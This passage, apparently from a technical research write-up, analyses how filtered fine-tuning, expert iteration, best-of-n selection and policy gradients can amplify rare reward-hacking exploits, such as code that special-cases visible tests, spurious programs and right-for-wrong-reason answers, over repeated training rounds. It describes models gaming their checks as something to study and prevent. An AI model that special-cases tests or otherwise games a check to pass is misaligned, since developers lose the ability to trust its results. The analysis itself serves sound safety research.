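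After that step, the policy π differs from the earlier policy β that generated the data. Corrêa and colleagues showed that each success sampled from β then has a weight proportional to β(y)/π(y). If training on honest solutions has made an exploit ten times less likely since it was sampled, the exploit now has ten times its original weight. Fine-tuning therefore raises its probability back toward its share of the data.

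Selection can also disrupt the cancellation. For example, removing duplicates raises the share of a rare exploit, so training would overweight it from the first step.

Even without such rules, the cancellation holds only on average. Suppose 16 attempts at the ordinary date task produce five successes, one of which is an exploit. The exploit share for this prompt is 20%, though its expected value is 0.17%. Policy gradient training would soon replace this batch, but fine-tuning reuses the same five answers on every pass.

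### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. In one of their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote four solutions to each of 100,000 questions, and they fine-tuned the model on the roughly 140,000 correct ones. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

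| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9 |
| Ordinary filtered fine-tuning | 24.0 |
| PPO | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 32.0 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning on the filtered answers | 35.4 |

They also examined how training changed the probabilities of individual tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning mainly raised the probabilities of the least probable tokens. Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised the probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others, and the reinforcement learning methods did the same more mildly.

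This repair should work against rare exploits. Suppose an honest solution and an exploit that special-cases the tests diverge at one token, where the honest token has a probability of 0.3 and the exploit's token has a probability of 0.0005. The honest token would get 600 times the weight. But the exploit's remaining tokens might each be quite probable, and would then keep most of their weight. Multiplying by the probability of the whole answer would discount them too, but such probabilities are so small that the model hardly learns. When Wu and colleagues tried this on human-style worked solutions, the average score stayed at about 16, compared with 31.6 for token-level weights.

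Dynamic Fine-Tuning also suppresses rare answers that are worth learning. On a set of factual questions, it lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.6%. Wu and colleagues explain that Dynamic Fine-Tuning reinforces answers the model was already likely to give.

### Importance weighting

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, started from the reward that a policy gradient maximizes. An average over the current policy's answers equals an average over the old policy's answers, provided that each answer counts π(y)/β(y) times. This ratio is the importance weight. Since any positive number x is at least 1 + log x, the expected reward is at least

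the average over old answers of reward × (1 + log(π(y)/β(y))).

With a reward of 1 or 0, only the successes remain in the objective, and their log-probability is the only part of it that training can change. Fine-tuning on filtered answers therefore maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact before the policy changes and loosens as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly describes fine-tuning as optimizing a stable but loose bound.

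The looseness of the bound matters for rare exploits. If an answer becomes 1,000 times less likely, its importance weight falls to 0.001, but the bound, 1 + log 0.001, is −5.9, and it keeps falling without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. In the ordinary date task, a policy that gave up the exploit entirely would lose at most 1 in 2,000 of the available reward, but its penalty under the fine-tuning objective would be unlimited.

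Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each stored answer's log-probability by an importance weight, which they compute from a slightly outdated copy of the model. They illustrate the effect with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward half the time, and the right lever always does. If the old policy chose at random, two-thirds of its successes came from the right lever, so ordinary fine-tuning on those successes produces a policy that pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time. Weighted fine-tuning produces a policy that pulls it every time, because each increase in the lever's probability also increases its weight.

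An exploit that always passes is like the right lever, so importance weighting could eventually make the model favor special-casing over honest attempts, as a policy gradient can. With ordinary fine-tuning, the exploit rate would stop at 0.17%, the exploit's share of the selected answers. The importance weight starts at 1 for every answer, so it doesn't discount an exploit for being rare, and the exploit's weight rises if the model begins to memorize it.

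The weights can grow without bound, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces written by another model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the weighted version scored 66.7% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later compared the weighted method with its own, which limits how far each update can move the model. It found that the two trained similarly, but the weighted method ended with lower performance.

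### Keeping full weight on successes

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that importance weighting gives almost no weight to a good answer that has become improbable, so the model takes a long time to recover it. Their algorithm, TOPR, instead gives every success a weight of 1 whatever its current probability. The table compares the weights of a stored success after its probability has changed, treating the answer as a single unit.

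| Method | Ten times less likely | Ten times more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 |
| Importance weighting, capped at 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Importance weighting, uncapped | 0.1 | 10 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0 |

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, TOPR also learns from failures, and it does apply the capped importance weight to them. A failure that has become ten times less likely counts only a tenth as much. Without this weight, training would keep lowering the probability of stored failures indefinitely, which eventually ruins the model. Le Roux and colleagues saw this happen when they used plain REINFORCE to train Llama 3 8B on stored answers to grade-school mathematics problems. PPO stayed stable but made little progress, because most answers soon fell outside its clipping range. TOPR kept improving and did substantially better than training on the successes alone.

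Another experiment tested the effect of giving successes full weight by comparing TOPR with a method that caps the importance weights on both successes and failures. When successes were a small part of the effective training data, lowering the probability of the many failures also lowered the probability of the successes, and only TOPR recovered it. When successes were plentiful, the two methods performed almost equally. TOPR would recover the probability of a rare exploit in the same way, and learning from failures would not counteract this, since the check never labels an exploit as a failure.

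Le Roux and colleagues combined TOPR with a selection rule they call Anna Karenina sampling. They drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with failures. This raised accuracy on the grade-school problems to 79.6%, from 75.4% with uniform sampling. Like other rules that keep one success per prompt, Anna Karenina sampling can raise the exploit share.

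### Replaying stored successes

Policy-gradient methods can also retain rare successes. *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) adds a memory buffer of high-reward answers to a policy gradient and splits the expected reward into a part from answers in the buffer and a part from all other answers. To leave the objective unchanged, the buffer's part must be weighted by the total probability that the policy gives to the stored answers.

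Early in training that probability can be tiny, so the method also sets a minimum weight for the buffer. Suppose the buffer for the harder date task contains only exploits, with a total probability of 1 in 2,000. Without a minimum, they would get 1/2,000 of the weight, as in an ordinary policy gradient. A 10% minimum would give them 200 times as much.

Recent methods also store successes, as d'Aliberti and colleagues do in their work on solution variety. Corrêa and colleagues collect valid solutions from every earlier version of a model but keep only the shortest plan for each task, breaking ties by choosing the one with the least reasoning. Keeping several solutions per task or breaking ties at random gave worse results. Their tasks have a reliable checker. In coding, a preference for short answers could replace a program that solves the task with one that special-cases a handful of tests,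 and the exploit would stay in the stored set until the model found something shorter.

### Memorizing an answer or learning a strategy

A model that learns to reproduce a stored exploit won't necessarily use exploits on other prompts. It might memorize one program for one task, or it might learn to special-case tests on coding tasks in general.

The outcome could depend on how much of the preference for special-casing is shared across prompts. Suppose we extend the simple policy so that the log-odds of special-casing on a prompt are the sum of a preference shared by all prompts and a preference specific to that one. Training on an exploit from one prompt raises both preferences equally. If that exploit were the only training example, the rate of special-casing on other prompts would have risen from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 50 by the time the model special-cased the trained prompt half the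 time.

Adding honest solutions to 600 other prompts pushes the shared preference down, and the push gets stronger as special-casing becomes more common. The rate of special-casing on new prompts then never exceeds about 1 in 600. Once the model has memorized the exploit, that example stops raising the shared preference, while the honest examples continue to lower it. More passes over the data would therefore entrench the exploit on its own prompt and reduce it elsewhere.

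This containment assumes that the honest examples and the exploit depend on the same preference. If exploits occur mostly on hard tasks and honest solutions mostly on easy ones, the model could learn to special-case the tests when a task looks hard, and the honest examples would do little to prevent it.

Results on how well fine-tuning generalizes are mixed. According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), fine-tuning matches reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of mathematics problems when both use the same number of prompts. In the paper's simplified theoretical model, reinforcement learning always carries over to unfamiliar mixtures of problems, but whether fine-tuning does depends on its data. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on repeated examples scored about five points higher than one fine-tuned on more varied,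 unrepeated examples, but about six points lower after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

### Training on a few examples

A few dozen successes can change a model's behavior well beyond the tasks they came from. Corrêa and colleagues had Qwen3 4B attempt 1,000 planning tasks in each of three domains: rearranging blocks, directing Mars rovers and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For each domain, they set aside a tenth of the model's valid solutions for validation and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on the rest for two epochs. The table gives averages over three runs.

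| Domain | Tasks solved before training | Tasks solved after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52 | 110 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 |

The test used the same 1,000 tasks, so the model could have memorized some answers. But in the blocks domain it had at most about 52 solutions to memorize and solved 110 tasks, so it solved at least 58 tasks without having seen a solution. In the rovers domain, it solved at least 90 such tasks.

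Ordinary fine-tuning on the 1,000 traces that Qin and Springenberg used raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 56.7%, although the competition problems were not in the training data. They also cite Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning with a single training example. That example was a problem to which the model kept writing new answers, whereas a stored exploit is one fixed answer.

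These examples were all valid solutions to reasoning tasks, and many of them probably reinforced the same useful habits. A single exploit among thousands of honest programs has no similar examples to reinforce it. The 20 exploits in the earlier coding example might reinforce each other if they all special-case the tests, since the planning results came from only about 30 to 50 solutions per domain. But the planning solutions made up the entire training set, so no other examples counteracted their effect.

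## What happens over repeated rounds

In expert iteration, small changes in the exploit share can compound from round to round. How that share changes depends heavily on whether the exploit merely passes the check or outperforms honest work, by passing more often or scoring higher.

The calculations below assume that each round of fine-tuning fits its data fully, so that the model then produces each kind of answer in the same proportion as it appears in the training set.

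### An exploit with no advantage

In the date task, the first round of filtering removes the failures and leaves an exploit share of 0.17%. A model that fits this data fully no longer fails, so later rounds filter out nothing and give the exploit no further advantage. The share still drifts because each new training set is a random sample of the model's answers. If the developers keep 12,020 answers per round, the number of exploits might go from 20 to 16 and then to 19.

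Biologists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, for neutral gene variants, which neither help nor harm. Each generation draws its genes at random from the previous one until a single variant remains. *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2016) notes that a neutral variant's chance of taking over equals its starting share. The average share across runs never changes, and every run ends at 0% or 100%, so the fraction of runs that end at 100% must equal the starting share. The exploit would therefore take over in one run out of 601 and die out in the rest. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) uses the same model for image generators trained repeatedly on their own output.

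Either outcome takes a long time if the dataset is large. *Population genetics* (2024), a set of lecture notes, derives how fast drift reduces the chance that two randomly chosen genes differ. For a dataset of M examples, the corresponding chance is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each round. With 12,020 examples, the chance takes about 8,300 rounds to halve, but expert iteration usually stops after a handful of rounds. A single exploit in the first dataset has a 73% chance of disappearing within five rounds, but if there are 20, about 97% of runs still have some after ten rounds.

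Drift is much faster on a single prompt. With ten answers per prompt, variety halves in about seven rounds. With one answer per prompt, a fully fitted model gives only the first kind of answer drawn from then on.

Real models rarely lose an answer completely. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a softmax policy generally leaves some probability on every answer it could reach, so an exploit that has died out can reappear, much like a mutation. Larger populations produce more neutral mutations, but each is less likely to take over, and the lecture notes show that the two effects cancel. If each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a new exploit, a takeover would begin only about once in a million rounds, regardless of dataset size.

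The balance between exploits and honest solutions depends on whether the model fully fits the filtered data in each round. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) modeled training as a continuous flow of small updates. They found that STaR then favors whichever correct answer is already more common, until that answer displaces the others. In the date task, this would make the exploit rarer.

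For GRPO, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model predicts random drift with no push either way. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude instead that GRPO favors the correct answer that was most likely at the start, which agrees with the analysis by Lochab and colleagues. The models differ in how an update changes probabilities. Rad and colleagues update stored preferences, so an answer the model samples more often gains more, whereas in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, the probabilities of all answers with the same reward grow by the same percentage.

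### An exploit that passes more often

Special-casing the tests works on many coding tasks and may pass more often than honest attempts. Suppose that each round uses new tasks, so that memorized answers don't help, and that training changes only how often the model chooses each strategy. If exploits always pass and honest attempts pass 20% of the time, filtering multiplies the odds of an exploit by five (1.0/0.2). A model that fully fits the filtered data starts the next round with these higher odds, and the filter multiplies them by five again.

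If the model starts with one exploit for every 10,000 honest attempts, the odds of an exploit are 0.0001. These odds reach 0.31 after five rounds and 1.56 after six, when the model exploits the check in 61% of its attempts.

This growth slows as the model gets better at the honest task, because the multiplier is the exploit's pass rate divided by the honest pass rate. Suppose the honest pass rate is 20% in the first round, then 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and 100% from the sixth round on. The exploit's odds would grow only 29-fold in total, and its share would level off at about 0.3%. If the honest pass rate stalled at 40% instead, the odds would keep growing 2.5-fold per round, and the exploit would make up the majority after ten rounds.

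A model's ability to solve tasks without reward hacking often stops improving. Havrilla and colleagues started with a 13-billion-parameter model that answered 3% of grade-school math questions correctly. Expert iteration raised this to 40% in about five rounds, and then accuracy plateaued.

Policy gradients also favor the strategy with the higher pass rate, but their speed depends on the difference between the pass rates, not directly on the ratio. Rad and colleagues analyzed GRPO with an unreliable check. The outcome depends on J, the fraction of correct answers the check accepts minus the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, though errors in the check slow this down, and they take over if J is negative. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the check. If honest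 attempts are treated as correct answers and exploits as wrong ones, J would be 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, and the exploit would take over.

A good value of J does not rule out a dangerous exploit, because J averages over all wrong answers. If one wrong answer in 2,000 is an exploit and the others all fail, the check accepts only 0.05% of wrong answers, but the exploit still passes every time.

The two kinds of training differ most while the exploit is rare. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a rare exploit's probability grows at a rate proportional to its square, because the model seldom samples the exploit and each update changes a small probability only slightly. Growing from 0.01% to 0.1% therefore takes ten times as many updates as growing from 0.1% to 1%. With filtering and full fitting, each of these tenfold increases takes about 1.4 rounds.

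### An exploit that scores highest

One round of best-of-n makes a rare top-scoring exploit nearly n times as likely, and repeated rounds multiply these factors. If a model already reproduces best-of-16 winners, the best of 16 new answers is equivalent to the best of 256 answers from the original model. After five rounds, it is equivalent to the best of 16⁵, or 1,048,576. An exploit that starts at one in a million then has a probability of

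1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,048,576 ≈ 65%.

The table shows the average exploit share for the examples so far.

| Rounds completed | Exploit and honest solutions always pass | Exploit passes five times as often | Exploit always wins best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.05% | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.026% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 1.2% | 0.41% |
| 4 | 0.17% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
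| 5 | 0.17% | 24% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.17% | 61% | nearly 100% |

The last column assumes an unlimited number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, 85% of runs have no exploit among the first round's winners, and if the model fits its data fully, those runs would never produce one later. In the other 15%, the exploit's share typically grows to about 2.5% after three rounds, 34% after four and nearly 100% after five. A run of this size is therefore likely to end with either no exploits or almost only exploits, and very unlikely to end near 65%.

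### Where repeated selection converges

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general result about such loops. Their motivating example is an image generator that shows users several versions of an image and uses the ones they pick to train the next model. In their analysis, a user who sees K images picks each with probability proportional to e^r, where r is that image's reward, so the image with the highest reward is the most likely choice but is not always chosen.

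Each round multiplies an image's probability by less than K, the number of choices, as in best-of-n, but here the multiplier depends on how far the image's score exceeds the others. With four choices, a rare exploit that scores one point above honest answers with equal scores becomes about 1.9 times as likely per round. If it scores three points above them, it becomes about 3.5 times as likely.

The margin affects only how fast the model converges. Ferbach and colleagues proved that with unlimited samples and full fitting, the model converges to the original distribution restricted to the answers with the highest reward. If only exploits reach the top score, the model eventually produces only exploits, however rare they were at the start. If some honest answers tie with them, the ratio between the two stays the same as in the original distribution, just as the exploit share stays at h/(h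 + l) with a pass-or-fail check.

They also found that, as the number of choices grows without limit, t rounds of selection give the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Developers can also mix reference data, such as answers from the original model, into every round. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this keeps the model within a bounded divergence of the reference distribution. But a top-scoring exploit can still become common. If each training set is half best-of-16 winners and half answers from the original model, the exploit becomes about eight times as likely per round while it is rare. Starting from one in a million, it would reach 49% after seven rounds and then level off near 50%. To keep it rare, the winners would have to make up less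 than 1/16 of the training set. If they made up 5%, the exploit would level off at about five times its original probability.

Image experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also suggest that a little reference data is not enough, because a limited amount of real data did not protect the generator from maliciously selected training images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to preferences that change along with the model, and this change in preferences affects where the loop settles.

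### Restarting from the original model

STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune the original model in every round, which discards the parameter changes from earlier rounds. An exploit can still return through the training data, because the latest model generated that data. If training made the model match its data fully, restarting would not change the exploit share, because the result would not depend on the starting point.

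When training only partly fits the data, restarting each round from the original model can limit how far an exploit spreads. Suppose that each round moves the exploit's log-odds halfway from their value in the model being trained to their value in the data, and that the exploit again passes five times as often as honest attempts. If each round continues from the latest model, the odds grow about 2.2-fold per round, and the exploit is in the majority after 12 rounds instead of six. If each round restarts from the original model, the odds never exceed five times their original value, because the gap between the original model and the data widens as the exploit spreads, and training covers only half of it.

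This limit depends heavily on how closely the model fits the data. If each round covers 80% of the distance to the data, the odds can grow at most 625-fold. At 90%, the limit is about two-million-fold, enough for an exploit that starts at odds of 0.0001 to dominate.

Keeping old answers can also preserve an exploit. Zelikman and colleagues build a new dataset in each round, so an exploit drops out of the data if the latest model no longer produces it. Havrilla and colleagues also restart from the original model, but they add each round's successes to those from earlier rounds. An exploit from the first round would stay in their data even if no later model repeated it.

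The measured benefits of restarting are in performance. Havrilla and colleagues found restarting crucial for the best results. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing on coding problems. The two did about equally well on APPS, the benchmark that supplied the training problems, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a separate benchmark.

But restarts did not prevent overfitting. On APPS, success on the training problems rose each round, while success on the test problems fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted a small set of problems. An exploit that spread over the rounds could produce the same pattern if it worked only on the training problems.

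### Lock-in after a repair

Lock-in means that the model keeps using an exploit even after the developers discover it and repair the check. The filter now discards the failed exploits, but it does not train the model against them. The model stops using the exploit only as training on honest successes displaces it.

If the model exploits the check in 99.9% of its attempts and honest attempts pass 20% of the time, 64 samples for a prompt have a 1.3% chance of including an honest success. Across 10,000 prompts, the training set would contain honest examples from about 130 prompts and no exploits. If the model's preference for the exploit is shared across prompts, those examples could reverse it quickly. If the model has memorized a separate exploit for each prompt, most prompts would provide no training examples, and their exploits would remain.

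Policy gradients can learn from failures, but GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every sampled answer fails. Rad and colleagues note that training cannot recover correct answers once their probability reaches zero. Either kind of training could therefore leave a thoroughly learned exploit in place.

Restarting from the original model each round makes it easier to recover from an exploited check. Developers can repair the check, run it on all their stored answers, discard the exploits and fine-tune the original model on the rest. In a pipeline that continues from the latest model, they would have to train the exploit out or return to an earlier version.

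To measure lock-in, researchers would need to train a model until it exploits a flawed check, repair the check, and then keep training the same model while tracking the exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead trained new policies from scratch with repaired reward functions. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new policies were nearly optimal, although much longer training made the glucose policy worse. These results support retraining from scratch after a repair, but they do not measure lock-in, because the new policies had no exploit to unlearn.

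### Performance compared with policy gradients

Most comparisons of the two kinds of training use checks that are hard to exploit, so they mainly measure how much repeated rounds improve skill at the task itself. Early results favored filtering. In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration matched or beat PPO in most of their tests.

In a revised version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately. GRPO and plain filtered fine-tuning both averaged 2.4 points more than in the first version, so GRPO stayed four points ahead. With the policy-gradient correction and clipping, the filtered method now came within 0.2 points of GRPO.

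*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger gap. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and compute a single number, such as a count or a median. Both methods used the same 73 prompts. Filtered fine-tuning used 192 answers per prompt, all from the original 4-billion-parameter model, while GRPO drew new answers at each of its 300 steps.

| Comparison | Filtered fine-tuning | Policy gradient |
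|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model, grade-school problems, after earlier fine-tuning | 53% | 51% (PPO) |
| Havrilla and colleagues, same size, simpler word problems, no earlier fine-tuning | 69% | 51% (PPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, plain filtering | 52.3% | 56.3% (GRPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, filtering with correction and clipping | 56.1% | 56.3% (GRPO) |
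| Chaudhry, one round of filtering | 66.9% | 77.8% (GRPO) |
| Chaudhry, three rounds of filtering | 70.1% | 77.8% (GRPO) |

Part of the difference may come from how often the developers draw new samples. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model at every iteration, and their filtered method came close to GRPO. In Chaudhry's experiment, moving from one round to three recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Chaudhry cautions that the three-round version also trained for more steps, and that rerunning the test on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

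Singh and colleagues tested whether extra rounds improve a model more than extra data in a single round. With three times as many samples in a single round, their model solved 40.3% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The gain from extra rounds was small, and if the check had been flawed, each new round of selection could also have made an exploit more common.

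Havrilla and colleagues suspected that filtering is more vulnerable than PPO to flawed rewards. Earlier studies had found PPO better than filtered methods at satisfying human preferences, where the reward comes from an unreliable model. Havrilla and colleagues took this as a sign that PPO resists over-optimization better because of its clipping and its penalty for moving away from the original model, and noted that expert iteration has no such protection built in. Gulcehre and colleagues had expected the opposite. Havrilla and colleagues based their argument on overall performance, not on a count of exploits.

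### Variety after repeated rounds

Training only on successes can quickly make a model's answers less varied. Xiong and colleagues found that their filtered method learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but the model's answers rapidly became less random and GRPO eventually overtook it. Allowing larger increases in token probabilities before clipping kept the answers more varied and improved later performance.

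Results for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, are mixed. Singh and colleagues found that their filtered training improved pass@k at every k they tested. In Chaudhry's experiment, the original model already solved 98 of the 100 test problems within 64 attempts, and neither method raised that number.

These measures provide little information about a rare exploit. Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the passing answer is valid or an exploit. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* measures variety by the effective number of distinct kinds of valid solution, which is the exponential of their entropy. For the date task's accepted answers, counting exploits as a separate kind would give 1.01, compared with exactly 1 if the exploit disappeared.

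## Evidence from answers that are right for the wrong reason

An early experiment tested how much weight training should give to improbable successes. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to translate English instructions into short programs. The network had no correct programs to imitate and learned only from whether its programs produced the right result. Nearly all the programs that did so were wrong translations of the instructions.

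### Programs that work by coincidence

One set of tasks, SCENE, involves a row of people in colored shirts and hats. An instruction might be to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program finds both people by their clothes. A different program moves whoever is wearing a red shirt to position 1, which happens to give the same final arrangement in this scene. Guu and colleagues call this a spurious program. It is an exploit because the check covers only the final arrangement.

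On average, they found at least 1,600 programs per example that gave the right result, almost none of which captured the meaning of the instruction. Spurious programs also tend to be short. An untrained network chooses each token almost at random, so a short program can be a hundred times as likely as a longer, correct one. The rare success here is the correct program, rather than the exploit as in the date task.

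### Three ways to weight a success

In most of their experiments, Guu and colleagues used beam search to find programs instead of sampling them. Beam search builds programs one token at a time and keeps only the most probable partial programs at each step, for example the top 32. Sampling automatically gives more weight to programs the model produces often, but beam search finds each program only once, so the algorithm has to set the weights explicitly. Guu and colleagues compared three ways to set them.

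The first is the policy's probability, π(y), which corresponds to REINFORCE. The second divides this by the total probability of the successful programs, giving π(y)/p. Fine-tuning on filtered samples gives successes this weight on average, and it corresponds to the log p objective. The third flattens the second by raising it to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

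(π(y)/p)^β / Σ (π(y′)/p)^β, summing over the successful programs y′.

Setting β to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 gives every successful program the same weight, however improbable it is. Removing duplicates from a filtered dataset has a similar effect.

Suppose the search finds one spurious program with a probability of 0.001 and one correct program with a probability of 0.00001:

| Weighting | Spurious program | Correct program |
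|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Divided by the total (β = 1) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Flattened, β = 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Flattened, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dividing by the total leaves the ratio between the two programs at 100 to 1, and only flattening changes it.

No weighting helps if the search misses the correct program, so Guu and colleagues randomized the beam search. For each place in the beam, the algorithm picks a random continuation with probability ε and otherwise takes the most probable one left. With the second weighting and a beam of 32, raising ε from 0 to 0.15 increased accuracy on SCENE from 33.4% to 50.8%. Widening the beam to 128 without randomization lowered accuracy to 24.5%.

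### Where flattening helped

The next table shows the share of test cases in which the network produced the right arrangement after three instructions. ALCHEMY is about mixing chemicals in beakers, and TANGRAMS is about rearranging a row of shapes. All versions used the randomized search, and each figure is the median of five runs.

| Weighting | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
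| Divided by the total (β = 1) | 61.3% | 65.2% | 50.8% |
| Flattened, β = 0.25 | 64.4% | 60.6% | 42.4% |
| Flattened, β = 0 | 63.6% | 54.0% | 61.0% |

Despite the first row, policy gradients can work on these tasks. Guu and colleagues' best run of REINFORCE with ordinary sampling reached 47.8% on SCENE and 68.5% on TANGRAMS, the highest TANGRAMS score of any method they compared. But REINFORCE made no progress until they added random choices to the sampling, which they note also makes the weights more even.

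Full flattening raised accuracy on SCENE by about 10 points and lowered it on TANGRAMS by about 11. Partial flattening did worse on SCENE than full flattening or none, so the benefit does not grow steadily as β falls. When Guu and colleagues tuned their final system on validation data, they chose β = 0 only for SCENE.

They explain that flattening ignores the network's own probabilities. This helps early in training, when those probabilities are unreliable, but hurts once the network has learned which programs are plausible. They suggest raising β toward 1 as training proceeds. TANGRAMS programs can refer to shapes only by position, and in this simpler language the network's probabilities may have been more reliable from the start.

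Flattening moves weight from common successes to rare ones, regardless of which are correct. This helped on SCENE because the correct programs there were often rare. It would hurt in the date task, where the exploit is the rare one. If the search found one correct program and one that special-cases the tests, with the usual odds of 600 to 1 in favor of the correct one, full flattening would raise the exploit's weight from 0.17% to 50%.

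A later study did not reproduce the benefit of flattening. Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, trained a model to answer questions about tables by writing database queries. Full flattening scored 31.3% and the unflattened weight scored 31.0%. Giving all the weight to the most probable successful query, the opposite of flattening, scored 41.6%. They also steered the search toward queries that share words with the question, which raised the 41.6% to 45.2% but did not help the flattened version.

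Steering the search also reduced exploits. With the best algorithm tested, the model's top-ranked query was spurious in 53 of 100 training examples without steering and in 23 with it. In these experiments, finding better candidates helped more than spreading the weight evenly over whatever the search found.

### When spurious updates cancel

Guu and colleagues examined one training example from SCENE, in which a man in a purple shirt and red hat moves next to another man. The network trained with ordinary beam search and the unflattened weight gave a probability of 0.887 to a single spurious program, which moved the second person in the row to position 2. The network trained with randomized search and full flattening gave its highest probability, 0.122, to a correct program and spread the rest over many others. The first network was more likely to pass the check on this example, so the reward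 did not reveal the problem.

They also point out that spurious programs may do less harm across a whole dataset than on one example. If many instructions mention a yellow hat, the correct programs all map those words to the same operation, so their gradients add up. The spurious programs depend on chance details of each scene, so their gradients may cancel.

The sum of 100 gradients of equal size is 100 times as long as one of them if they all point in the same direction, but typically only about 10 times as long if they point in independent random directions, because the length then grows with the square root of their number. For the 20 exploits in the earlier coding example, the sum would be 20 times as long as one gradient if they all pointed the same way, and about 4.5 times as long if their directions were random.

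An exploit avoids this cancellation if it works on many prompts and the model can tell from the prompt that it will work. Special-casing the tests meets both conditions, unlike moving whoever is wearing red to position 1, which fails in most scenes. Special-casing works on any coding task with visible tests, and the model can recognize these tasks by the tests in the prompt. The programs would differ in their inputs and expected outputs, but training on each would reinforce the same habit of copying expected outputs into if-statements.

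Even in SCENE, the network trained with ordinary beam search kept one spurious habit. At test time, it referred to people only by their position in the row, never by their shirts or hats. Some position always works in training, though the right one changes from scene to scene, so the updates could reinforce using positions in general without consistently favoring any particular one.

### Wrong reasoning behind correct answers

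The same problem appeared when language models began to write out their reasoning, because a filter that checks only the final answer also accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues noticed this while developing STaR. To collect more successes, they tried sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. This produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and training on them consistently made the model worse. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. STaR's usual low-temperature sampling kept most such answers out, so avoiding rare successes worked better in this case.

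How many flawed successes pass the filter also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer 30% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. On a multiple-choice question with five options, 14% of its attempts would be lucky guesses, making up 32% of its successes. If the answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, lucky guesses would make up only 0.2% of its successes. Zelikman and colleagues describe filtering out bad reasoning in easily guessed tasks as an open problem.

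They also describe a reusable exploit. In some experiments they included examples with the correct answer marked as a hint, so that the model would not forget how to use hints. The model apparently learned that the final answer always matches the hint. When it was asked where a man might wait for his wife to arrive from France, its reasoning supported the airport, but it answered "train station", the option marked as correct.

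*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often expert iteration leads to faulty reasoning. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each grade-school problem and trained it on all those with the right final answer. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for mistakes in each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

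| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
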